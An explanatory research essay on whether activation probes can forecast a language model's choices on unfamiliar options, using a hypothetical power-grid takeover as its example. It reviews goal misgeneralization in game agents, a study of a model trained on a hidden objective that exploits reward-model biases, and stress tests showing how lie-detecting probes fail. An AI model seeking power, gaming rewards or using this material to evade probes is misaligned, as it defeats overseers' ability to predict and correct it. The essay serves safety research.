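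A good version of the test would vary whether the options are coercive and whether power is useful for the goal. It would compare the power vector with random vectors and with vectors for related ideas such as status and violence. It would also have the model describe the steered option, since adding the power vector might make the model interpret "organise the office files" as a plan to control the office.

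Apparently nobody had published this test with a feature for power by early October 2026. In the closest published experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors at the words for half of their 64 activities and measured how Claude's stated preferences changed. They note that their method of building vectors from stories could work for many other concepts, so a similar experiment using stories about people gaining power looks feasible.

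In a related experiment, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered four models with features found by sparse autoencoders, using ten features for each of five moral concerns, and gave the models a moral questionnaire. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and concern, these features changed the relevant score more than a single vector for the whole concern did. Steering ten features can therefore change the values a model states, at least on a questionnaire.

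*The Pain Axis* (2026) measured models' choices, and its results show why researchers can't guess a feature's effect from what it represents. At the strength used in the study, steering with a vector for pain made models choose relief less often, although one might expect the opposite. It also made them choose harmful options over harmless ones, with the harm directed at the user, at other models or at themselves. Vectors of the same length for other emotions led to different choices. The pain vector's effect wasn't simply due to damaged knowledge, since on a set of 100 factual questions, a model with 32 billion parameters gave 138 correct answers out of 200 with the vector and 137 without it.

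The researchers also replayed 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model. The pain direction became active without any steering, but in 560 first choices the model never pressed a button whose only effect was harm. Steering had produced a choice that ordinary activity in the same direction did not. A test of a power feature would therefore need to include strengths that the feature reaches when the model reads about real options, because an effect that appears only at extreme strengths wouldn't provide the weight needed for a forecast.

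## What happens in networks whose training reward is known?

Nobody knows what weight Gemma or Claude should put on power, so it is hard to check a forecast about it. But when researchers train a network to play a simple video game, they write the reward themselves. After training, they can move an object or add one the network has never seen, then compare what the network does with their forecast, and a wrong forecast does no harm.

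Many of these networks already output an estimate of value, so researchers don't need to train a probe. In an *actor-critic* design, one output (the *actor*) gives the probability of each action, and another (the *critic*) estimates the reward still to come. Training uses the critic's estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. As with the value neurons, "value" here means expected reward, not preference.

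### What the critic's value depends on

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character runs to the right, dodging buzzsaws and enemies, to reach a coin at the end of the level. Each level has a new computer-generated layout. Only the coin earns a reward, so the critic's output is roughly the chance of finishing the level.

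To find out which objects raised or lowered that estimate, the researchers used a method called *integrated gradients*. It scales the activations at one layer up from zero to their actual strengths and adds up how much each one changes the value along the way:

$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha$$

Here $A(x)$ is the activation for image $x$, $F$ is the part of the network that turns that activation into a value, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The attributions add up to the estimated value minus the value the network would give if all these activations were zero.

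A feature's attribution can depend on the option's other features, as the power-grid example shows. With the interaction, a takeover with harm 1 and power 6 was worth −3. Integrated gradients divides this into −4.5 for harm and +1.5 for power. In an option with the same harm but no power, harm would contribute only −3.

In CoinRun, the attributions usually had the expected signs, positive for coins and negative for hazards. To test them, the researchers edited the network so that later layers no longer received the direction for buzzsaws, or the one for enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage that it failed because of each hazard:

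| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| edited for buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| edited for enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |

Each edit mainly affected the intended hazard. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise in the last column. The network edited to be blind to buzzsaws must have had other ways of detecting them, since the original network failed 32.2 per cent of levels because of buzzsaws when the researchers made them invisible in the game itself. The test measured collisions, which depend on the actor, whereas the attributions explained the critic. The test therefore confirms that the features matter for playing the game, but it is less direct evidence about how they affect value.

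The critic sometimes responded to coins and buzzsaws that weren't there. Its estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin, and fell from 94 to 85 per cent when the crouching character looked like a buzzsaw. Both errors lasted a single step and didn't affect what the network did.

Some attributions also had the wrong sign. Hilton and colleagues suspect this happened because certain objects nearly always appeared together. For example, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three fit the training levels equally well, but they give different values to a coin with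 no wall beside it.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers also ran this test on the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it ran past the coin too. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

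An agent can collect many coins without aiming for them. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better because it dodged better.

Langosco and colleagues then examined the critic, using 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the weighted sum, the network's coin feature might respond only weakly to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or it might have little weight there. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which would require different corrections to a forecast.

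The critic didn't predict the actor's behaviour either. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An agent that followed this estimate would have stopped there or come back, but the actor went straight through in all 114 cases. This can happen because the actor doesn't use the critic's estimate to choose actions. The two are separate outputs of a shared network, and each can learn a different substitute for the coin.

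A preference vector is less exposed to this problem because researchers fit it to the model's actual choices. But Gemma could choose without its preference vector, so the vector might still fail to predict the model's choices on unfamiliar options.

The agents ran past the coin much less often when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The corresponding data for a forecast about power would be choices in which power comes without the things that usually accompany it.

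### A yellow gem and too many keys

Moving a coin changes only the position of a familiar object, but in another experiment Langosco and colleagues added new objects. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

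Here the researchers knew the reward exactly and could easily have listed the two relevant features, colour and shape. But they couldn't have predicted the agent's choice from that reward, because every rewarded object in training had been both yellow and a line, just as every coin had been next to a wall. They would have needed evidence from inside the network or from a test like this one.

A third game is closer to the question of resources. The agent collects keys, uses them to open chests, and gets a reward only for opening a chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then reversed the ratio, which made half of the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it already had.

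The agent had learned to collect keys, which were only ever a means to a reward, and it kept collecting them after it had enough. If a language model learned to seek power in the same way, a forecast based on how useful power would be for the task could underestimate how much it would seek. The experiment only recorded behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the critic also gave the spare keys a high value.

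### Moving the target inside the network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. An agent that had always found the cheese in the top-right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with slightly more varied training, in which the cheese could be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. In new mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time.

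The network seems to have two goals, and how close the cheese looks helps determine which one it pursues. Three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese, were enough to predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy which goal the network would reach. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps.

About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of 16 × 16 activations. In 11 of these grids, activation was high at the position of the cheese. To test whether these 11 grids guided the network, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. The network's most likely move changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

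The researchers could also redirect the network by hand. Setting a single activation in one grid to 5.5 often made the network go to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 grids helped slightly, raising an average score for reaching the target from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also locate cheese in ways they hadn't found.

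The grids still tracked the cheese in places where it had never been during training, so this representation generalized well. But the network could still go to the corner instead of the cheese. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese near the top right, the network went there, but when the copied activations put the cheese far from that region, it did not. The feature's influence therefore depended on the location it indicated, which a single weight would not capture.

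Steering had a similar limitation. The researchers made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector for the top-right corner had an effect when added but none when subtracted. Testing only addition or only subtraction could therefore have made one of the vectors seem to do nothing.

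### Actions missing from the data

CoinRun's critic gave too little value to a coin in an unfamiliar place. The opposite error, too much value for an unfamiliar action, is a well-known problem in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a network learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try anything itself. A common method, Q-learning, estimates the future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Training moves each estimate towards

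$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is the discount, and the last part is the value of the best action in the next situation $s'$.

That "best" action may be one that nobody in the record took, so the network can only estimate its value. Suppose there are four untried actions, each really worth 5, and the network estimates them at 3, 4, 6 and 7. The estimates are right on average, but the formula uses the highest, which is 2 too high. With a discount of 0.9, the estimate for the previous action then becomes 1.8 too high, and the error spreads back to earlier actions. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes how the error can compound, because raising the estimates of similar actions can further raise the estimate of the untried one. An agent that could act would try the action, get less than it expected, and correct the estimate,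 but an offline agent learns only from the record and can't make this correction.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error* and give an example that is small enough to work out by hand. Imagine two rooms, A and B, and two actions, "go to A" and "go to B". Going from A to B earns 1 point and everything else earns nothing, so the best plan is to walk back and forth. The record contains one trip in each direction, both part of this plan. The learning method, which is simpler than a neural network, values an action in a new situation by looking at how the same action turned out in similar situations. With a discount of 0.9, it gives these values for an agent in room B:

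| Action in room B | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| go to A | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| go to B (stay put) | 5.26 | 4.26 |

The true values assume that the agent acts perfectly afterwards. "Go to B" looks good because it earned a point in the record, but in the record the agent started from room A. The agent therefore stays in room B and never earns another point, even though it learned from a perfect example.

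Fujimoto and colleagues trained neural networks to control a simulated hopping robot. One network learned from a million steps taken by an expert. It soon began to choose actions the expert hadn't taken, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task. In another test, two networks learned from the same data at the same time, but only one had chosen the actions in that data. The other did worse in every trial.

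The researchers restricted the network to actions resembling those in the recorded data. In all their main tests, the restricted network did at least as well as the agent that had produced the data. The restriction avoids unfamiliar actions but doesn't make their estimated values more accurate. The problem is still current. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the same explanation of why choosing the action with the highest estimated value is dangerous, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes learning from actions whose estimates are less uncertain.

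A wrong estimate can still help predict behaviour. A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so the estimate of 5.26 correctly predicts that it will stay in room B. The CoinRun critic's estimate was wrong about the reward and did not predict the action either. A high estimate for taking over the power grid could be wrong about the reward and still be a correct warning, provided the network acts on it.

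The reading could also be an error in the probe. This becomes more likely if researchers scan thousands of descriptions for the one with the highest value, because the search will favour options that the probe overestimates, just as taking the maximum does in Q-learning.

### Reward models

Chatbot training often uses a *reward model*, a network that scores answers based on examples of which answers people prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argued that researchers should audit such learned rewards to check that they capture what people want.

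A reward model is a convenient test case because researchers know exactly where its value is. As Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Probing Preference Representations*, a typical reward model is a language model with one extra layer, which calculates the reward from the last activation:

$$r(x,y) = h(x,y) \cdot w_r$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is the answer. This looks like a probe, but $w_r$ is part of the model, so we know it is the right direction. The difference between two rewards gives the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other. In one example, a short, correct answer about mitochondria scored 1.23, and a long, inaccurate one scored −0.92. The difference of 2.15 corresponds to a probability of about 90 per cent that people would prefer the short answer. As with the coin and the wall, we can't tell from this pair alone whether the model rewarded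 the first answer for being correct or for being short.

Huo and colleagues trained probes to test whether the last activation contains information about six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and length. The harmlessness probe was 90.9 per cent accurate on one reward model with 8 billion parameters. On another reward model, UltraRM-13B, accuracy was 54.5 per cent, compared with 78.1 per cent on an ordinary Llama chat model of the same size. Accuracy on a third reward model was also exactly 54.5 per cent, so the probes on these last two reward models were probably predicting the more common label every time.

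If no direction in the last activation separates harmful answers from harmless ones, then $w_r$ can't either, because it is itself a direction in that activation. The reward for a new kind of harmful answer would then depend on other qualities, such as how helpful it seemed.

An accurate probe for length doesn't show that length affects the reward, since a reward model can represent an answer's length without rewarding or penalising it. Huo and colleagues estimate how much the model relies on a quality by measuring how close an answer's activation is to typical activations for that quality. They find this useful for judging how far to trust a reward. But the distance ignores $w_r$, so an activation could be close to those of typical long answers even if length had no effect on the reward. The dot product of $w_r$ with a direction for length would measure length's effect directly, and no later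 layers could change it.

Knowing the reward model's values still doesn't tell us the chatbot's values. The chatbot learns from the reward model's scores, as the CoinRun agent learned from the coin, and could learn to pursue something that merely accompanied high scores.

### A hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an unusual goal. They made up 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They first trained the model on documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, although the second stage had never rewarded it for doing so.

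Like the power grid, the five biases were something the model had read about but never acted on. A forecast that gave each of the other 47 biases its own weight, such as one for chocolate, could not have predicted these five. A forecast could have predicted them only by using the feature that the 47 had in common, which is that reward models are said to like them.

The researchers then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model without telling them about its goal. Three teams could inspect the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, which revealed features related to the biases of reward models, as well as searches of the training data and tests of behaviour, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

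The teams were looking for the model's goal rather than predicting how strongly it would favour each option, but a model like this would be well suited to testing such predictions. Researchers could fit a preference vector to its choices among answers that exploit the 47 biases, use the vector to predict its choices about the other five, and then compare those predictions with what the model chooses.

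## When does the readout stop being informative, and how can one tell?

A linear probe returns a number for any input. If someone types random letters into the ice-cream network, the network still produces an activation, perhaps (2, 3). The preference vector (1.1, −0.2) turns that into 1.1 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.6, slightly more than the value for snow. You can't tell from the number that the input was nonsense, so if you get a reading for a takeover of the power grid, you need another way to tell whether it is informative.

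### Three sets of weights that fit the same choices

Suppose a network has only ever chosen among options whose helpfulness equals their power. The table gives the value of each option under three pairs of weights, with the weight on helpfulness first (all the figures are invented):

| Option | Helpfulness | Power | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer a question | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
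| run a meeting | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| coordinate a rescue | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| take over a power grid | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

All three pairs fit the familiar options perfectly, and a million more options of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them. For the takeover, they predict 0, 10 and 5.

Ridge regression would still return a single answer. The squared weights add up to 4 for each of the first two pairs and only 2 for (1, 1), so the penalty pushes the answer close to (1, 1), which predicts about 5. That prediction comes from the penalty and is not evidence about the network.

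Researchers can fix this problem in the probe by collecting choices about safe options in which helpfulness and power vary independently. For example, proofreading a letter is helpful but gives no power, while setting the rules of a game that nobody plays gives a little power but helps nobody. With enough of these choices in the probe's training data, only one pair of weights will fit.

A separate problem is that the network's own weights can depend on their random starting values. The simplest possible network computes a weighted sum of helpfulness and power. If it learns from the first three options by small steps that reduce its squared error, every step changes both weights by the same amount, because the two features have equal strength in each of those options. The difference between the weights therefore stays fixed throughout training. A network that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at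 (1.2, 0.8), and one that starts at (−0.5, 0.7) ends at (0.4, 1.6). The two networks assign matching values to each familiar option, but the first values the takeover at 4 and the second at 8, only because their starting weights differed.

More probing could show which of these two networks a researcher has. But the same training could produce either one, so a reading from one network would be weak evidence about its successor, even if developers reused the same data. A larger network might also merge helpfulness and power into one feature, since nothing in its training required it to separate them, and then there would be no separate weight on power to find.

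### What unlimited data would leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much behaviour can reveal about an agent's reward, given unlimited data. In the most favourable case, someone compares every possible pair of stretches of behaviour and makes more mistakes when the two are close in value. These comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. Error-free comparisons would show only which option is better, but the frequency of mistakes also shows how far apart two options are, and fitted utilities rely on the same fact.

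If the comparisons cover only complete runs from the usual starting points, they don't constrain the reward for anything those runs can't reach. An option that was never offered is in roughly the same position. Any value for it would fit the data, however much there is.

A change in consequences causes a less obvious problem. Suppose pressing a button leads to outcome A half the time and to outcome B otherwise. The outcomes could be worth 3 each, or A could be worth 10 and B −4. Either way, pressing the button is worth 3 on average. In a new environment where the button always leads to B, pressing it is worth 3 in the first case and −4 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the consequences of enough actions change, a reward inferred from the old environment is "essentially unconstrained" in the new one.

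The result covers anything that can be calculated from the expected future reward of each action, including the output of a perfect probe for expected reward. Such a probe would read 3 for the button in both cases. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action. That seems realistic for a power grid, where logging in to a simulated grid and logging in to a real one lead to very different outcomes.

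Some of the ambiguity does not affect a forecast. An agent could receive an extra reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ at every step, where $\Phi$ is any score for a situation, such as how much power the agent holds, and $\gamma$ is the discount. Over a whole run, these rewards cancel out except for an amount that depends only on the starting situation, so the best policy stays the same in every environment. For the harmful kind of ambiguity, Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, much as varied options would separate helpfulness from power.

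### Probes at right angles

The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at right angles to each other, yet they fit the familiar options equally well. Gilg and colleagues found something similar in Gemma: several vectors at right angles to each other predict utilities on familiar topics about equally well, but only the first, the original preference vector, also predicts them on new topics.

They also tried the first three vectors on Gemma playing other characters, using about 20 persona prompts. The second vector did nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. The third averaged about 0.50 on characters with positive or intrinsic values, but only about 0.16 on those whose prompts explicitly reversed Gemma's usual preferences. So the second vector carried over to new characters, even though the cross-topic signal had collapsed once the first vector was removed. A vector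 that works on one kind of unfamiliar material may not work on another, and a takeover might differ from ordinary tasks in both topic and character.

Researchers can't tell whether two probes are interchangeable by comparing the directions of their vectors. Gilg and colleagues found that probes trained on different personas had an average cosine of only 0.09, which is close to a right angle, yet a probe trained on one persona often predicted another's preferences. Whether two probes are interchangeable depends on the activations they are applied to, so researchers have to compare their outputs on the option in question.

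### Extreme options and strange ones

Networks seem to treat a new option differently depending on whether it is extreme, with far more power than any earlier option, or strange, with properties no earlier option had.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines how networks respond to extreme inputs when each unit outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. If one property keeps growing, each unit eventually stays either on or off, and the network's output then follows a straight line. The paper proves this for very wide networks with two layers. In experiments with other widths and depths, the output became almost perfectly straight just outside the range of the training data.

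Suppose training rewards power according to the earlier curve, 0.6 × power − 0.1 × power², but only for power between 0 and 2. At 2 the reward is 0.8 and the slope is 0.2. A network that extrapolates from there in a straight line would value a power of 6 at 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, although the curve gives 0. A probe reading of 1.6 would then match the network's value but exceed the true reward, as with the overestimates in offline reinforcement learning.

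Even when the true value is a weighted sum of features, these networks learn to extend it correctly only under strict conditions. Xu and colleagues prove that training data covering every direction is enough. In principle, two well-chosen examples per feature are sufficient, one with some amount of the feature and one with the opposite amount. For helpfulness, harm and power, six examples would be enough, including an option that takes power away. Errors were much larger when the researchers held one feature constant or allowed it only one sign. Ordinary data often has such gaps, as when every camel in a collection of photographs stands in a desert.

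Strange inputs can have the opposite effect. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on ordinary inputs, such as upright digits, and tested them on increasingly unusual ones, such as rotated digits. The outputs moved towards a constant that was usually close to the best guess for a network that can't see its input. For a network trained to predict utilities with the smallest squared error, that guess is the average utility of its training options. The pattern appeared in eight datasets of images and text. One exception was adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network.

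The weights in later layers seem to line up with the directions in which familiar inputs vary. Less of an unfamiliar input's activation lies along those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants dominate the output.

A middling value for a takeover could therefore mean that the network is indifferent to it, or that the network barely represents what makes it unusual. A probe can also miss something that the network does represent. The 4,000 tasks used to fit Gemma's probe can differ from one another in at most 3,999 independent directions. Gemma's activations have at least 1,377 other directions, and ridge regression gives those no weight because the tasks contain no information about them. If Gemma represents something about the takeover along one of those directions, the reading will be the same as if Gemma didn't represent it at all.

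Kang and colleagues measured how strange new inputs were by training a small classifier to tell them from training inputs. Researchers could train the same kind of classifier on activations. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish descriptions of the takeover from ordinary tasks, and 1 means it always can. A high score is only a warning, since mathematics is easy to tell from fiction, yet the preference vector still carried over between topics.

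It may be possible to build a warning into the readout. Some of the networks predicted both a value and a spread around it, and the spread grew as the inputs became stranger. Others could name a category, scoring 1 point if right and −4 if wrong, or abstain and score 0. With ten equally common categories, a blind guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on the constant output with the best average score will abstain. A value readout with a similar option might return "no reading" for strange inputs instead of an average value. Neither study used models like Gemma, so the design would have to be tested on them.

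### The longer record of truth probes

Researchers have been trying to detect true and false statements inside language models for longer than they have been looking for preferences, and they can check their results because they know which statements are true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier set of truth probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. They trained each probe on statements about several subjects, such as animals and cities, and tested it on a subject they had left out. Accuracy on scientific facts was between 81 and 83 per cent.

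They then negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy fell to 37–41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–60 per cent. The probes had apparently found something that correlates with truth in simple positive statements.

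Gilg and colleagues also tested the preference vector mainly by leaving out a subject. These truth probes did well on that test but failed when the word "not" was added. A value probe needs a similar negation test, perhaps comparing "take control of the server" with "hand back control of the server". The two descriptions share most of their words, but a model that favours one might well avoid the other.

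More recent probes have similar weaknesses. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested eight earlier probes, including three from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). The 8,916 test answers came from three models, which answered factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A good probe should score the assistant's true answers above the character's false ones.

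At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. A probe could succeed by noticing the character and ignoring the answer, so the researchers also placed both answers after the character's prompt. In another test, they told the model to put its answer in square brackets, then compared a right answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means that the probe always ranks the false answer higher:

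| What the probe's training contrasted | Own prompts | Character's prompt for both | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| honest or deceptive role-play (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| replies to "Did you lie?" after honest or false answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
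| true and false statements, including wrong answers given on instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes look about equally good in the first column of results. In the last column, all four tend to score a false answer that follows the instruction higher than a true one that doesn't, so they respond at least partly to compliance. The fifth probe, which the researchers developed themselves, is trained on data that includes questions the model is told to answer wrongly. These questions separate truth from compliance, just as a task like proofreading a letter separates helpfulness from power.

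Its perfect score on the bracket test isn't surprising, because the researchers designed its training data to remove that weakness. The second column is better evidence, since the training data contained no flat-earthers. But a probe can pass these tests and still fail on others. On the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the bracket test and on two other tests for misleading correlations, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other misleading correlations probably remain.

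A value probe's scores might also reflect compliance rather than preference, since adding Gemma's preference vector made the model more compliant. Researchers could test this by telling the model to pick the task it likes less, then checking whether the probe scores that task higher or the one the model prefers.

Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the model to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. A language model that read the written reasoning remained fairly accurate, at 0.82, partly because the study had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. The nearest result for values is that the ordinary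 Qwen model's probe failed on the version trained to be a sadist.

A more encouraging result comes from *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which used probes to judge which of two texts was better. The probes generally agreed with human raters more often than the models' own written verdicts did. On comparisons designed to mislead, the probes lost accuracy but held up better than the written verdicts. These probes compare two activations that differ only in the final answer, which cancels much of the irrelevant content. However, they predict human ratings or correct answers, not which option the model itself would choose.

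### Checking a reading

Some checks test only the probe. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks*, in which researchers replace the real labels with arbitrary ones and train the same kind of probe again. For utilities, they could give each topic a random score. If a probe trained on these scores predicts them as well as the original probe predicts real utilities, the original's accuracy may show only that it can recognise topics. Because the check uses familiar data, passing it doesn't show that the probe still works on unfamiliar options such as a takeover.

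Another check is to compare several probes on the new option. In the first example, the three probes' forecasts of 0, 10 and 5 would reveal the problem immediately. But a researcher who trained ten ridge probes on different samples of the familiar options would get about 5 from all of them, because they share the same penalty. It is more revealing to search for the highest and lowest readings among all the probes that fit almost as well as the best one. For ridge regression, leaving out the constant, these are

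$$\hat v(x) \pm \sqrt{\delta\; h(x)^\top \left(H^\top H + \alpha I\right)^{-1} h(x)}$$

Here $\hat v(x)$ is the usual reading, the rows of $H$ are the training activations, $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\delta$ is how much worse the fit may be. With the three familiar options and $\alpha = 0.1$, the range for the takeover is about 17 times as wide as for an option with 2.5 each of helpfulness and power. The usual reading is about 5 for both, so only the range shows that the takeover's reading is a guess. A narrow range wouldn't prove the reading right, because every probe in the search could be wrong in the same way.

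Causal experiments test whether the network uses what the probe reads. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that, on unfamiliar inputs, internal variables that helped cause a language model's answer predicted whether it would be correct better than features chosen without regard to their causal role. If the same holds for preferences, researchers should be wary of choosing a layer only because its probe is most accurate on ordinary tasks. In Gemma, the layer with the most accurate probe came well after the layers where steering changed choices.

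Correctness is different from preference, and a preference vector that affects choices about ordinary tasks might not affect choices about a takeover. Researchers can partly check this by giving the model a hypothetical choice that includes a takeover, steering along the preference vector at the words describing it, and seeing whether the model's stated choice moves as much as it does for ordinary tasks. If it hardly moves, the reading for the takeover probably isn't connected to the choice.

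The most demanding check is for researchers to write down a prediction before they offer the option. They should also fix the layer, position, wording and any exclusions in advance. Such details may explain the conflicting results for the evil character, and the BART forecast looked excellent only after an exclusion made in hindsight. The prediction should be a probability of choosing the option, and researchers should compare it with simpler forecasts, such as those from a probe on a text encoder or the model's own answer when asked.

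Nobody can safely complete this check on a real power grid, but researchers can approach it in steps. They might use the readout to predict the model's choices about managing a calendar, then a shared budget, then administrator rights on a test server, then a simulated grid. If the predictions fail at the test server, there is little reason to trust the readout for a real grid. Even if they all succeed, the result may not carry over from the simulated grid to a real one, especially if the model can distinguish the two.

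### A test with a known answer

When a prediction fails, researchers can't tell what went wrong unless they know what the network values. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) made models whose values are largely known by training versions of GPT-4o to choose among things like flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated weights on each option's attributes. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately. Outsiders can't read GPT-4o's activations, but they could train a model with public parameters in the same way.

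Researchers could train model A to value helpfulness at 2 and power at 0, and model B to do the reverse, on options where the two vary independently. They would then fit a probe to each model using only choices among options where helpfulness equals power. Both models make the same choices there, so any difference between the two probes' forecasts must come from the activations. For an option with helpfulness 0 and power 5, the correct forecasts are 0 for A and 10 for B.

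If the activations contained only separate features for helpfulness and power, ridge regression would predict about 5 for both models. Now suppose that each model also has an evaluative representation, at right angles to those features and with a strength equal to the option's value. On the familiar options, this strength is always twice that of either feature. A lightly penalised ridge probe would divide its weight among the three directions, with about 1/3 on helpfulness, 1/3 on power and 2/3 on the evaluation. The forecasts then separate:

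| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| right answer | 0 | 10 |
| probe with only descriptive features available | 5 | 5 |
| probe with an evaluation also available | 1.7 | 8.3 |

An evaluative representation can thus provide information that the familiar choices don't, though the probe still mixes in some of the descriptive features. The experiment would show how close real probes come to the last row. It could also compare the probe's reading from a description with a prediction from feature weights, and repeat both for kinds of options absent from training.

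A third group of models would learn only from options where helpfulness equals power, each with different random starting weights or a different order of examples. If these models later made different choices about the new option, the differences would measure how much the training left undetermined. A good probe should still predict each model's choice.

Training might not instill the intended weights exactly, so researchers would have to offer the models the new option as well as compare the probes' readings with those weights. If model B avoided power in a new setting and its probe had predicted this, the probe would have worked even though the training had failed. The probes' success would also be weaker evidence about ordinary models if brief training on explicit attributes produces simpler value representations than chatbots acquire over their whole training.

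## What would a successful reading show about the model's preferences?

Suppose a model has never been offered administrator rights on a test server. Researchers show it a description of the rights and use the probe's output to predict that it will choose them over a proofreading job 80 per cent of the time. They then make the offer 100 times, and the model takes the rights 81 times. The prediction was accurate, but there are at least three possible explanations for why.

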